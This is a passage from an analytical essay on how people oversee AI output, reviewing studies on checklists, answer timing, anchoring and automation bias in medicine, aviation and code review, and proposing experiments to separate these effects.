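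Their other task fits the sceptical view less well. Participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, too long to read in that time. They scored 49% alone and 77% with the model, whose own best score was 67%. The length of the conversation made no difference, and few participants can have known the answers already. Many asked the model for a quotation that supported its answer, then searched the story for it. This is the kind of easy verification Fok and Weld recommend, and it worked for lay people using a weak model, apparently because they had the source in front of them and could understand it. Recchia's participants, by contrast, had the whole internet to search, and they were working in fields where they could not always interpret what they found.

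### Prompts about an AI's plan

An experiment on office writing used source material that participants could understand. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI output for five tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Advait Sarkar, one of the researchers, also proposed the "provocateur". For each task, GPT-4o, now an old model, had produced a plan of four to six steps and a draft that followed it. Three of the five plans contained a seeded error (a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant extra steps), which also appeared in the draft.

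Participants read the plan and the draft and rated how ready they were for use. A control group then simply clicked a button to proceed. The others had to complete a forcing step first:

- The assumptions prompt asked what the AI must have taken for granted in a step of its plan. People picked from several suggestions or wrote their own.
- The "what if" prompt asked which step was most critical, and what would happen if it failed or changed.
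- A fourth group answered both prompts in turn.

Everyone then rated the output again and wrote feedback. The researchers read the feedback to see whether each person had found the seeded error or correctly found nothing wrong.

People over-relied on the AI least with the assumptions prompt and most with the "what if" prompt. The difference between those two groups was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.008), but neither prompt differed significantly from the control, nor did the combination. The tests appear to have treated each person's judgements on different tasks as independent, which tends to make differences look more certain than they are.

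The experiment showed only that the assumptions prompt did better than the "what if" prompt, and the "what if" group may have done worse than people who just clicked the button. It did not establish that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance compared with no prompt, though most readers would take that from the abstract's claim that it "most effectively reduced overreliance without increasing cognitive load".

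The paper's adjusted analysis, which allowed for differences between participants and tasks, contradicts the abstract. As printed, it gives the assumptions group lower odds of an accurate judgement than the control group (odds ratio 0.45, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.75). Most likely, the researchers coded the outcome backwards, so the model predicted mistakes instead of accurate judgements.

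| Prompt | Rank for accuracy in the raw results | Adjusted accuracy as printed | Adjusted accuracy if the coding is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Both prompts | 2 | 42% | 58% |
| None | 3 | 52% | 48% |
| "What if" | 4 | 58% | 42% |

The printed figures put all four groups in the opposite order to the raw results. They also reverse the effect of the tasks: people judged the error-free tasks more accurately than the tasks with errors in the raw results, but less accurately in the model. Adjusting for differences between people could hardly cause this second reversal, since everyone did all five tasks. The appendix even describes the result as *fewer* incorrect judgements with the assumptions prompt.

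If the coding is reversed, the odds of an accurate judgement were about 2.2 times *higher* with the assumptions prompt than with no prompt, which would give the abstract some support. But the reversal is inferred from the pattern of numbers. The appendix also gives two very different p-values for the comparison with the control group, 0.002 and 0.33, and the usual correction for multiple comparisons would not explain so large a gap. Until someone reruns the analysis, it is safer to rely on the raw comparison, in which none of the prompts did clearly better than no prompt.

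Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 people as they tried the different versions, and the interviews suggest how a prompt can help even after someone has seen the draft. One participant had skimmed the draft and didn't know where to start checking. After reading the assumptions prompt, this person went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI had assumed it had information that the source material did not contain. The prompt gave other participants a reason to return to sources they had passed over, and a doctor reviewing the metformin reply also needs a reason to look at the original again. With the "what if" prompt, participants had to imagine consequences, and several found this tiring. The assumptions prompts were written for each plan, while the "what if" prompts came from a template, so the difference between them may not be due to the type of thinking they called for.

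People's impressions of the prompts were a poor guide to how well they worked. In the main experiment, people rated the two prompts together as significantly more helpful than the assumptions prompt alone, but their judgements were no more accurate with both.

### A list without the answer

Recchia's list group always read GPT-4's conclusion before seeing the list, and Ghosh's participants had already read and rated the draft, so neither experiment tested a list in place of an answer.

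Ten people in Recchia's experiment worked without AI, and their results hint at what happens when people don't see the answer. They researched the same 48 questions without seeing GPT-4's answers or its lists. Their average score was 73%, about the same as everyone else's, but their individual scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the main groups. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of those 106.

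One reading is that GPT-4's answers pulled everyone's scores towards its own 75%, which helped the weakest researchers and held back the strongest. The two top scores also show that a determined person could answer most of these questions from the web, so the difficulty of the subjects can't fully explain why the list group did no better. If the groups had been alike, the chance of both top scores coming from the group of ten would have been less than 1%. But Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to this group at random, and ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

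A fair test would need another group that sees the checklist but not the answer. GPT-4's checklists could not simply be reused for that group, because the notes beside the items often gave the answer away. In the Lojban example, according to one note, the item would help determine whether option A was the correct translation of "crying", and according to another, the AI seemed confident about the opening phrase. Recchia and colleagues have a related worry that people who can guess what an AI would conclude may be biased towards that conclusion without ever seeing it. A checklist meant to replace the answer would have to be generated from the question alone and give no hint of which answer the AI favoured.

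## Whether the expert should judge before seeing the AI's answer

In Recchia's and Ghosh's experiments, people already had the AI's answer when they used the list or prompt, so the problem may have been the timing rather than the list. Suppose a doctor works through a checklist on the metformin message before any draft appears, and so spends a few minutes thinking about the patient without seeing a dose. If that time is what helps, the hospital could drop the checklist and have the doctor write down a dose before opening the draft. But a doctor who has forgotten to consider the patient's kidneys will write "1,000 mg" as readily before seeing the draft as after it, and only the checklist item would remind them of the blood test.

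An expert who sees the AI's answer first may be affected by anchoring, the tendency for a judgement to stay close to whatever figure or conclusion came first. A doctor who reads "1,000 mg" may ask whether that dose is too high instead of asking what the dose should be. This can happen even when the doctor doesn't trust the AI, and a person's own first guess can also become an anchor.

An AI system can show its answer at once, on request, or after the person has recorded a judgement. Radiologists call the first arrangement concurrent reading. In the third, the AI is a second reader. The critiquing programs ONCOCIN and AIDA used the third arrangement by design, because they could comment only on work the user had already done.

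### Button, wait or first decision

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested all three arrangements on 199 lay people. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from about ten options and chose a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but for a quarter of the meals it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

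Some participants worked without AI. Others immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation, and one version also showed a confidence figure whenever the AI was unsure. The remaining designs added a forcing step, in which people had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own decision first and then revise it, or wait 30 seconds while the AI appeared to process the image. The table shows results for the choice of ingredient to remove.

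| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing steps reduced over-reliance by 16 points but left overall accuracy unchanged. We can infer from the figures that when the AI was right, people with a forcing step found the ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. Because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong, this small loss offset the large gain on its wrong suggestions.

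The three forcing steps did not differ significantly. Asking people to record a decision did no detectably better than making them wait 30 seconds, which fits the view that people mainly need time to think before the answer appears. However, only about 45 people tried each design, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The button may instead have worked because people could not follow suggestions they never opened.

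When the AI was wrong about a meal, people with a forcing step still did much worse than people without AI. Those who decided first presumably got around 49% of these meals right at first, like the group without AI. If their final accuracy was near the 27% average for forcing steps, many of them gave up a right answer after seeing the AI's wrong one.

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the direct evidence for this is modest. People found the designs with forcing steps more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their trust in the AI and their wish to use the system were not significantly lower. The claim is based more on the finding that people who trusted and liked the system did worse when the AI was wrong. That correlation could mean only that people who trust an AI follow it more often.

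The dislike was clearer among people who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. They trusted the AI less and were less keen to use it when it came with forcing steps, although they gained at least as much as anyone else. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy on the first choice rose from 8% to 29%, compared with a rise from 9% to 26% among people low in the trait.

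### Help that changes from case to case

If a forcing step lowers accuracy when the AI is right, it makes sense to use it only when the AI is likely to be wrong. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues built a system that chooses the kind of help for each question (*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 2024). Lay people decided which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person, such as an obese cook who wanted to become more flexible. The system could give no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation.

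The researchers first gave 142 people different kinds of help more or less at random. From the results, a learning program estimated how often each kind of help a led to a right answer in each situation s. The version designed for accuracy then chose the best one:

π(s) = argmaxₐ P(correct | s, a)

There were 64 possible situations, depending on the person's need for cognition, their performance so far, the point that decided the answer, and whether the AI was right.

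In experiments with 316 and 964 people, those with this adaptive system were right 70% to 77% of the time, compared with 65% to 69% for those who always saw a recommendation and explanation. The AI alone was right on 71% of the questions in the first experiment and 73% in the second. The experiments included only three fixed or random alternatives: always recommending, always explaining without recommending, and choosing the help at random. Harvard's engineering school, though, announced that the method had improved performance more than any other type of AI support in use today.

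The larger problem is that the system had information on whether the AI was right. The researchers used this as a stand-in for the AI's uncertainty and acknowledge that it is unrealistic. Because there were only two options, the system could have scored 100% by choosing the other option whenever the AI was wrong. The result is good evidence that withholding wrong answers helps people, as expected, but it doesn't show whether a real system could identify which answers to withhold.

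When people had to click a button to get the AI's help, those with a low need for cognition clicked it 21% of the time, and those with a high need for cognition clicked it 52% of the time. A doctor with 40 messages to answer might well never ask for the AI's help.

The form of help also mattered when the timing was the same. When the AI was wrong in the first experiment, people answered incorrectly 72% of the time if they saw only its explanation, compared with 63% if they also saw its recommendation. The explanation usually described the merits of an exercise from one of the two sets, so the hidden recommendation was easy to guess. This comparison was exploratory, and in the larger experiment the difference held only for people low in need for cognition. Still, it suggests that hiding an AI's recommendation may not prevent anchoring if people can see its explanation.

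### Radiologists and doctors who judged first

Experts might respond differently, because they have a trained judgement to record. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, while the other eight recorded their diagnoses before seeing the results and could then revise them.

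Final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91% of findings when radiologists saw its results from the start and on 89% when they judged first. This gap understates the AI's influence, because only 7% of the findings were present and radiologists and the AI could easily agree that most were absent. The red flag that the AI raised whenever its confidence in a finding reached 60% gives a better measure. Findings just above and just below that threshold should be much alike, so a sudden jump in diagnoses there suggests that the flag influenced radiologists. The jump was 24 percentage points for those who saw the AI's results from the start and 11 for those who judged first. The second group rarely revised their diagnoses, so their jump probably reflects real differences between the findings, which leaves roughly 13 points as the effect of having the flag in view.

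The right answer is fairly clear for findings on which radiologists usually agree, so these findings give the best evidence of whether the radiologists who judged first caught more of the AI's errors.

| | AI results from the start | Judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the AI when it was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 4% | 6% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2.1 | 2.0 |

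Judging first seems to have made the radiologists slightly more willing to disagree with the AI, but no better at knowing when to. These differences could be due to chance. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 91% with concurrent reading and 90% with judgement first, while the AI alone reached 94%. The order had the least effect on findings that needed urgent care, where it made almost no difference to how often radiologists followed a flag. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the results.

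The two groups of radiologists differed more in their opinions of the AI than in their accuracy. Those who saw the AI's results from the start called them useful for 36% of images, compared with 17% for those who judged first, although with so few people this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Those who judged first also rated the AI lower for speed (2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2), even though both groups averaged just over three minutes per image.

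Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison with a language model in *From Tool to Teammate*. They randomly assigned 70 American doctors to use a customised GPT-4, now an old model, as a first or second opinion on difficult written cases. Doctors in the AI-first group pasted in the case and could use the model from the start. Those in the AI-second group answered alone, then pasted in the case and their answers. The model replied with its own diagnoses and a summary of where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, with comments on both.

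Doctors who saw the AI's output first scored 85%, and those who judged the case first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points). The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most directly. Both groups scored higher than the 75% the second group had scored before seeing the AI's output.

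These results favour showing the answer early, at least with a model that is usually right. They don't establish which order leads experts to accept fewer of the model's errors, because the scores combine cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong. The form of help also changed with the order, since everyone in the second group was meant to get the synthesis, but it was optional in the first.

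The researchers had told the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but in the transcripts those answers still appeared to influence its analysis. The model could therefore repeat a doctor's mistake in what looked like an independent second opinion. A hospital can avoid this by having the AI produce its answer before it receives the doctor's.

### When the first judgement becomes the anchor

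People can become reluctant to change a judgement once they have recorded it. The radiologists in Fogliato's second group changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. Judging from the accuracy figures, the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements that remained. The radiologists had avoided anchoring on the AI's answer but were still anchored to their own. Similarly, Dong's teachers resisted planted errors but also ignored good advice.

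Emergency doctors were more willing to change their minds. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, asked 231 doctors in Türkiye to look for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, first alone and then with an AI's markings. In 339 instances, a doctor working alone missed a subtle collapse. After the AI correctly marked the spot, the doctor chose to order a CT scan in 62% of those instances.

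Some of that 38% may have accepted the diagnosis and seen no need for a scan, so the figure may overstate stubbornness. Many of the questionnaire answers were also contradictory. The researchers used only X-rays that the AI had read correctly, so the study couldn't measure how many doctors would have followed a false alert.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) included false advice. In it, 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones looked for injuries and other abnormalities on X-rays of arms and hands. They first gave their own judgement, then saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI, and then saw its diagnosis. The AI was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. After seeing its diagnosis, students said they had changed their minds 33% of the time and qualified radiographers 19%.

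When the AI was wrong, students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4%, and qualified radiographers' from 68.6% to 64.3%. When it was right, accuracy rose by 13.0 points for students and 14.7 for radiographers. So recording a judgement first did not reliably protect people, particularly beginners, from bad advice. This agrees with the cases in Goddard's review where people gave up a right answer. The sizes of the drops are uncertain, because people first judged single images but gave their last answer for a whole examination, and the study reports no statistically significant effect when the AI was wrong. The study also had no group that saw the AI's diagnosis from the start, and such a group might have done even worse.

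How much a first judgement helps depends on how often the expert and the AI are each right when they disagree. In an invented example, an AI is right on 90 of 100 cases, a doctor working alone is right on 80, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right on 72 cases, only the AI on 18, only the doctor on 8, and neither on 2. Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer helps the doctor keep the correct answer in the 8 cases, but the doctor may also keep a wrong answer in the 18.

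A doctor who never revises ends with 80 right answers. One who accepts 60% of the AI's valid corrections, and gives up a quarter of the answers that only the doctor had right, ends with about 89. That doctor shows good judgement but still does slightly worse than copying the AI every time. If the AI were right on only 80 cases, each would be right alone on 16, and the same doctor would reach about 86, well above the 80 that either would get alone. Judging first is therefore most useful when the expert and the AI are about equally good, and refusing to revise loses more right answers as the AI improves.

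The hardening doesn't seem inevitable. In Everett's trial, the doctors who answered first improved their diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases after seeing the AI's response and made them worse in 12. Fogliato's radiologists saw only a flag and a percentage, while Everett's doctors got reasons and a direct comparison with their own answers. That may be why Everett's doctors revised so much more. If so, the form of the AI's output matters even when the expert answers first. But the tasks also differed, and it is probably easier to add a diagnosis to a list than to reverse a yes or no.

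### An experiment that crosses form with order

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to vary the checklist and the timing independently. They could do this with doctors answering patient messages, some with sound AI drafts and some with faulty ones, where every doctor eventually sees the draft:

| | Draft from the start | Draft after a recorded judgement |
|---|---|---|
| No checklist | Group A | Group B |
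| Checklist | Group C | Group D |

Group C gets the checklist beside the draft. Group D works through the checklist before recording a judgement. If only order matters, B and D will send fewer faulty replies than A and C, and D will do no better than B. If the checklist's items themselves help, C will do better than A, and D will do better than B. If a checklist helps only people who haven't yet seen an answer, C will do no better than A, much as in Recchia's experiment, but D will do better than B.

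The checklists must not reveal the AI's draft. Groups B and D would also need equal time before the draft appeared, or D might do better just because it had longer to think. The researchers should keep the doctors' first judgements and compare them with the final replies, to count how often doctors abandoned a right answer and how often they refused a valid correction.

The third possibility would be the hardest to detect. Suppose the share of faulty drafts that a doctor corrects varies between doctors with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point effect. They would need about 125 doctors to test whether the checklist or the order matters on average, and about 500 to test whether the checklist's effect is 15 points larger in one order than in the other. Biro's study of AI-drafted replies had 20 doctors.

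## Whether a list makes people miss what is not on it

A checklist can help a doctor catch one error and make another easier to miss. Suppose the patient who asked about metformin also mentions, in the last line of the message, three days of vomiting, which can quickly become dangerous for someone with diabetes and weak kidneys. The AI's list covers only the dose, other medicines and allergies. A doctor who works through it will probably correct the dose, but may then send the reply without mentioning the vomiting. Without the list, the doctor might have read the message more slowly and noticed it.

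Critics of checklists expect fewer commission errors, such as sending the wrong dose, but more omission errors, such as overlooking a patient's vomiting. Supporters can reply that a doctor with 40 messages to answer would often have missed the vomiting anyway. Almost all the evidence comes from similar cases: cockpit warnings, electronic checklists for pilots, computer marks on mammograms and AI reviews of code.

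### Events the aid did not announce

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the first direct comparison of people doing the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges moved into the red. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned this group that the aid could fail but the gauges and the map were always right.

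Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| Average per student | With aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

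Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) presents the error rates as alarming for modern cockpits, but leaves out the last two rows. With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses where it worked. They lost about two to omission errors and four to commission errors, for a net gain of about five. At these rates, the aid would no longer give a net gain once it failed on about 20% of events instead of 12%. Students would presumably have relied less on a worse aid, so the true threshold may be higher.

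On average, the students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Students who agreed that it let them offload responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). They seem to have handed over part of the job to a device they knew to be imperfect. They had a strong reason to do so, because the joystick needed constant attention. A doctor reading one message at a time has no such second task, so the gap between 41% and 3% may be much larger than any effect of a checklist on a doctor.

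In a second experiment in the same report, 144 students flew with the aid, alone or in pairs, and half of the crews saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction. This reminder had no significant effect on either kind of error, and neither did a second crew member. Telling students during training that they must verify every instruction did not help significantly either. Explaining both kinds of error in training reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 with ordinary training, but did not change omission errors.

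"Verify" is about the shortest checklist possible, and not a good one, because it doesn't tell anyone where to look. It also appeared only when the aid gave an instruction, so students had no reminder for the six events the aid failed to announce. An AI-written checklist beside a draft has the same limitation if its items cover only what is in the draft. The metformin draft gives a dose but doesn't mention vomiting, so such a checklist might have an item about the dose but would have none about vomiting.

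### The false engine fire

Professional pilots made commission errors too. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots who were used to computerised cockpits fly simulated routes with opportunities for both kinds of error. On a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the warning display showed a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show whether an engine was on fire. According to Aviation Today, nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although they said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

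Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, adds that pilots justified the shutdown by citing several indicators they "remembered" as confirming the fire, none of which had been present. Mosier calls this phantom memory and suggests that experience can make it worse, because experienced pilots know what they ought to see.

These pilots in effect had a checklist of five items in their heads, and it did not protect them from a false answer on the screen. Their memories also show why asking people what they checked isn't a reliable way to find out. A doctor who remembers the kidney result looking fine may never have opened it. However, no group of pilots faced the same situation without the warning, so the study shows how pilots responded to a false warning but not how much it worsened their performance.

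Pilots who felt more accountable for how they used the automation verified it more often and made fewer errors. This is a correlation, and more careful pilots may already feel more accountable.

### A checklist that ticks itself

The closest study from before language models compared different kinds of checklist. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, describe three versions tested in a NASA flight simulator by 12 airline crews, who flew a routine trip with four legs:

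- a paper checklist
- an electronic list that kept track of the items but required the crew to acknowledge each one
- an electronic list that sensed when an item was complete and marked it so without the crew doing anything

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) reports on a simulated engine shutdown with two electronic checklists and a paper one, probably from the same set of flights. It also compares crews who worked from the checklist with crews who carried out the steps from memory. The results suggest that making the procedure more automatic, either by having crews work from memory or by giving them a list that displays the state of the aircraft, discourages them from gathering information. With such a list, crews may rely on what it shows about a system and not look at the system itself.

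An item on a paper checklist, such as "fuel switch: off", prompts the pilot to look at the switch. If the list ticks itself, a sensor reads the switch and the pilot looks at the tick instead. The item is now a statement that the switch is off, which the pilot can accept or doubt like any other finished answer. An AI could change the metformin checklist in the same way by ticking "dose checked against latest kidney test" before the doctor sees it. If the AI had read last year's test by mistake, the doctor would see a wrong answer presented as a completed check, which is perhaps harder to doubt than a bare "1,000 mg".

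Ticks may also prevent accidental discoveries, because someone who reads only the ticks can't find anything the list leaves out. But a pilot who looks at the engine instruments to confirm one item can notice that the gauge beside it is wrong. A doctor who opens last week's blood test for the kidney result will also see the potassium level, which isn't on the list.

The 1992 study had only 12 crews. Aviation Today reports that, in what appears to be this experiment, 75% of crews with a self-sensing checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews with a paper one, and it treats the shutdowns as mistakes. If the crews were in three equal groups, that is three crews out of four against one out of four. A gap at least that large would appear about half the time even if the type of checklist made no difference. The study is better evidence of how a checklist can turn into an answer than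 of how often this leads to errors.

### What electronic checklists prevent

Boeing built its electronic checklist because crews were making mistakes with paper ones. *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001) identifies 15 such mistakes, including skipping an item, losing one's place after an interruption and confirming an item that is not done. The electronic checklist on the Boeing 777 addresses all but one. A box on the screen moves to the next incomplete item, items linked to sensors turn green only when the switch is in the right position, and the words "checklist complete" appear only when every item is done.

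The worst accident Boorman describes happened in Detroit in 1987. The crew skipped the taxi checklist, the only one with an item for the flaps. The first officer then read out the before-takeoff checklist, which had no item that would have revealed that the flaps were not set. A warning system that should have alerted the crew did not work. The aircraft crashed just after takeoff, killing 156 people. Boorman thinks the 777's list would very likely have prevented the crash, because it would have displayed the taxi checklist until the crew finished it.

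To estimate the overall benefit, two Boeing employees analysed 81 accidents between 1978 and 2001. For each one they estimated the probability that a checklist error had occurred and the probability that an electronic list would then have prevented the accident. They multiplied the two probabilities for each accident and added up the results, so an accident with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8 counted as 0.4 of an accident prevented.

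| Electronic checklist | Accidents prevented, of 81 |
|---|---|
| Tracks progress, but has no sensors or link to the warning system | 8.3 |
| Adds sensors and brings up the right list for a fault (Boeing 777) | 15.2 |
| Also alerts the crew if a list is incomplete before takeoff or landing | 19.5 |

Nearly half of the 777 list's estimated benefit therefore comes from sensing and automatic selection, and sensing is the feature that worried Mosier and colleagues. The estimate is probably too favourable. One analyst had designed the list, the other trained pilots to use it, and Boorman acknowledges that they were not unbiased. They also looked for accidents involving a checklist error and asked whether the electronic list would have helped, so they could not count accidents that an electronic list might cause. For example, if the warning system falsely reported an engine fire, the link that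 brings up the right list for a real fault would presumably bring up the fire list.

The two sides also count different things. Boorman counted skipped checks, not omission errors. A list could eliminate skipped checks and still make people worse at noticing what is not on it.

### Letting the checklist flip the switches

Linskens, Reitsma and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Automated Electronic Checklist for Non-Normal Event Resolution Tasks*, tested a more automated checklist at Delft University of Technology. When a pilot pressed a button, the checklist moved most of the switches itself and hid those steps. The pilot still did the irreversible steps and those that need both pilots' agreement. Six airline pilots used this checklist for a simulated electrical failure and a hydraulic leak, while six others used a copy of the Boeing 787 checklist.

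Pilots with the automated list spent 31% less time on the checklists for the electrical failure and 42% less for the hydraulic leak. They also chose where to land in about half the time, with a median of 233 seconds instead of 475 for the electrical failure. The two groups' ratings of their workload and awareness of the situation did not differ significantly. But the median awareness rating was lower with the automated list in both scenarios, and a real loss could easily go undetected with six pilots per group. The pilots wanted more feedback on what the automation had done.

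The experiment offers no evidence on whether the automated list led to more errors. Linskens and colleagues did not study automation bias. They also did not measure accuracy, because both lists counted as complete only once every step was right. A faster choice of airport could mean that the pilots had more attention to spare or that they considered fewer things.

In one case, pilots overlooked something their checklists left out. After the electrical failure, the checklists told them to land at the nearest suitable airport but left them to work out what "suitable" meant. The nearest airport allowed only an approach in which the aircraft navigates by its own computed position instead of following a radio beam from the runway. Some airlines do not permit that approach after such a failure. None of the 12 pilots considered whether it was still permitted, including those whose own airlines forbade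 it, and nine chose that airport. The checklists did not prevent the oversight, but they may not have caused it, since no pilot dealt with the failure without one.

### Marks on mammograms and comments on code

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious places on a mammogram. These marks are more like checklist items than cockpit instructions are, because they show the reader where to look and leave the diagnosis open. In *Effects of Incorrect Computer-aided Detection (CAD) Output on Human Decision-making in Mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) asked 20 trained readers to examine 60 cases with such marks. Thirty of the cases had cancer, and the researchers chose the cases so that the software had gone wrong on half of those 30. Another 19 readers then examined the same cases without the software.

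Readers with the software detected fewer of the cancers on average, and the difference was largest for cancers the software had failed to mark correctly. Critics of checklists fear this pattern, and here it appeared in experts doing their own job. The evidence is weaker than a randomised result because the researchers added the second group afterwards to explain what they had seen in the first. The software also failed in a high share of cases, so the lower overall detection rate is a poor guide to ordinary screening. Radiologists in the Swedish trial found more cancers with AI support, but a total can rise even if they become worse at finding the cancers the AI leaves unmarked.

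Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 experts review programs with or without a review already written by a language model, and recorded more than 50 hours of their work. The experts considered most of the model's comments valid, and tended to focus on the places it had pointed out instead of searching the rest of the code. Those who started from its review reported a larger number of minor problems than those who worked alone, but not a larger number of serious ones, and they saved no time.

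An AI review is a critique, but like a checklist, it gives the reader a set of places to look. The recordings show where people's attention went, which the pilots' memories could not have shown. The experts found about as many serious problems with the AI review as without it, so the recordings do not show that it made them worse overall. The experts may have found more serious bugs in the places the model named and fewer elsewhere, or neither number may have changed. The model is also out of date, and reviewers who keep to the places named by a better one would miss less.

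In a more extreme case, none of GPT-5-mini's gardening subtasks was about deception. But the model also put together the final answers, so people's attention was only part of the problem.

### How a gap in the list becomes a gap in the review

A list can make people miss unlisted problems by using up their time. If a doctor has three minutes for a message and the list takes two, one minute remains for everything else. A list can also lead people to stop too early, because finishing the last item feels like finishing the review.

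A further mechanism works through what people infer from an item's absence. When an AI writes a list for one particular message, a doctor may reasonably take it to cover whatever matters in that message. Suppose one draft in 30 has a wrong dose, and the AI includes an item about the dose for 90% of those drafts and for 30% of the rest. If the list has no such item, the odds of a wrong dose are

1/29 × 0.10/0.70 ≈ 0.005

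or about one in 200. A doctor who then checks the dose less carefully is making sensible use of the list, but will miss nearly all the wrong doses that the AI overlooked. A fixed list, printed before anyone read the message, supports no such inference. The absence of an item about vomiting on a standard list for prescription requests tells the doctor nothing about whether this patient has been vomiting. On this argument, lists tailored to the case might produce more omission errors than fixed ones, even though their items are more relevant.

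These mechanisms call for different remedies, as Alberdi et al. warned. More time would help a doctor who ran out of it, but not one who had concluded that the dose was fine. A difference in mechanism may also explain why the students' training reduced only commission errors. They could catch a wrong instruction by looking at one gauge at a known moment, but catching an event that the aid had not announced meant watching everything constantly, a job the aid had seemed to take over.

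### Separate hit rates for listed and unlisted errors

A single hit rate can't settle the dispute, because it mixes errors that the list covers with errors that it doesn't. If u is the share of errors that are not on the list, the overall hit rate is

H = (1 − u) × H(listed) + u × H(unlisted)

Suppose doctors without a list catch 40% of all errors. With a list, they catch 70% of the errors it covers but only 25% of the others. Out of 20 errors, the totals would be:

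| Errors not on the list | Caught without a list | Caught with the list |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 8 | 13.1 |
| 10 of 20 | 8 | 9.5 |
| 16 of 20 | 8 | 6.8 |

The list and its effect on the reader are the same in every row, but the list looks excellent in the first row and harmful in the last. Its benefits and harms cancel out when two-thirds of the errors are unlisted. An experimenter who both writes the list and plants the errors can produce any of these results unintentionally. Recchia's experiment can't show whether a list makes people miss errors it doesn't cover, because every list beside a wrong answer had at least one item that experts thought would help.

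Comparing the two hit rates within one group would not be enough either, because people tend to list the errors they can foresee, and those may be easier to catch even without a list. Researchers could instead write two checklists of equal length, each covering a different half of the seeded errors, and give one group of doctors the first list, another the second and a third no list. Each error would then be listed for one group and unlisted for another. Compared with the group that had no list, a higher hit rate on listed errors would show how much the list helps, and a lower hit rate on unlisted errors would show how much it makes doctors miss.

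Doctors would have to name the fault they found, because a doctor who rejects a draft over a harmless phrase has not caught an overdose in it. Naming the fault would also let researchers tell which false alarms a list item had prompted. Researchers should report serious errors separately, because catching three more misspelt medicine names does not make up for missing one emergency.

Such an experiment would need about 50 doctors, half with a list and half without, if each had six unlisted errors to catch. That gives roughly 150 chances to catch an unlisted error in each condition, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 25% in the share caught. It would need somewhat more doctors if some are much better at catching errors than others.

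## Whether people carry out the checks or only tick them

A doctor who answers 40 patient messages a day, each with a list of checks beside it, will have seen 1,000 lists after five working weeks. By then the doctor may still open the kidney result every time before ticking that item, or may tick it without looking. Experiments on AI assistance are usually too short to show which. Recchia's participants each did about 16 hours of research, and Ghosh's reviewed five tasks. Airlines, nuclear plants and hospitals have required checks for years, so they offer better evidence of what happens when a check becomes routine. That evidence is indirect, because people wrote those lists in advance and used them without an AI's answer on the screen.

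### The bomber with locked controls

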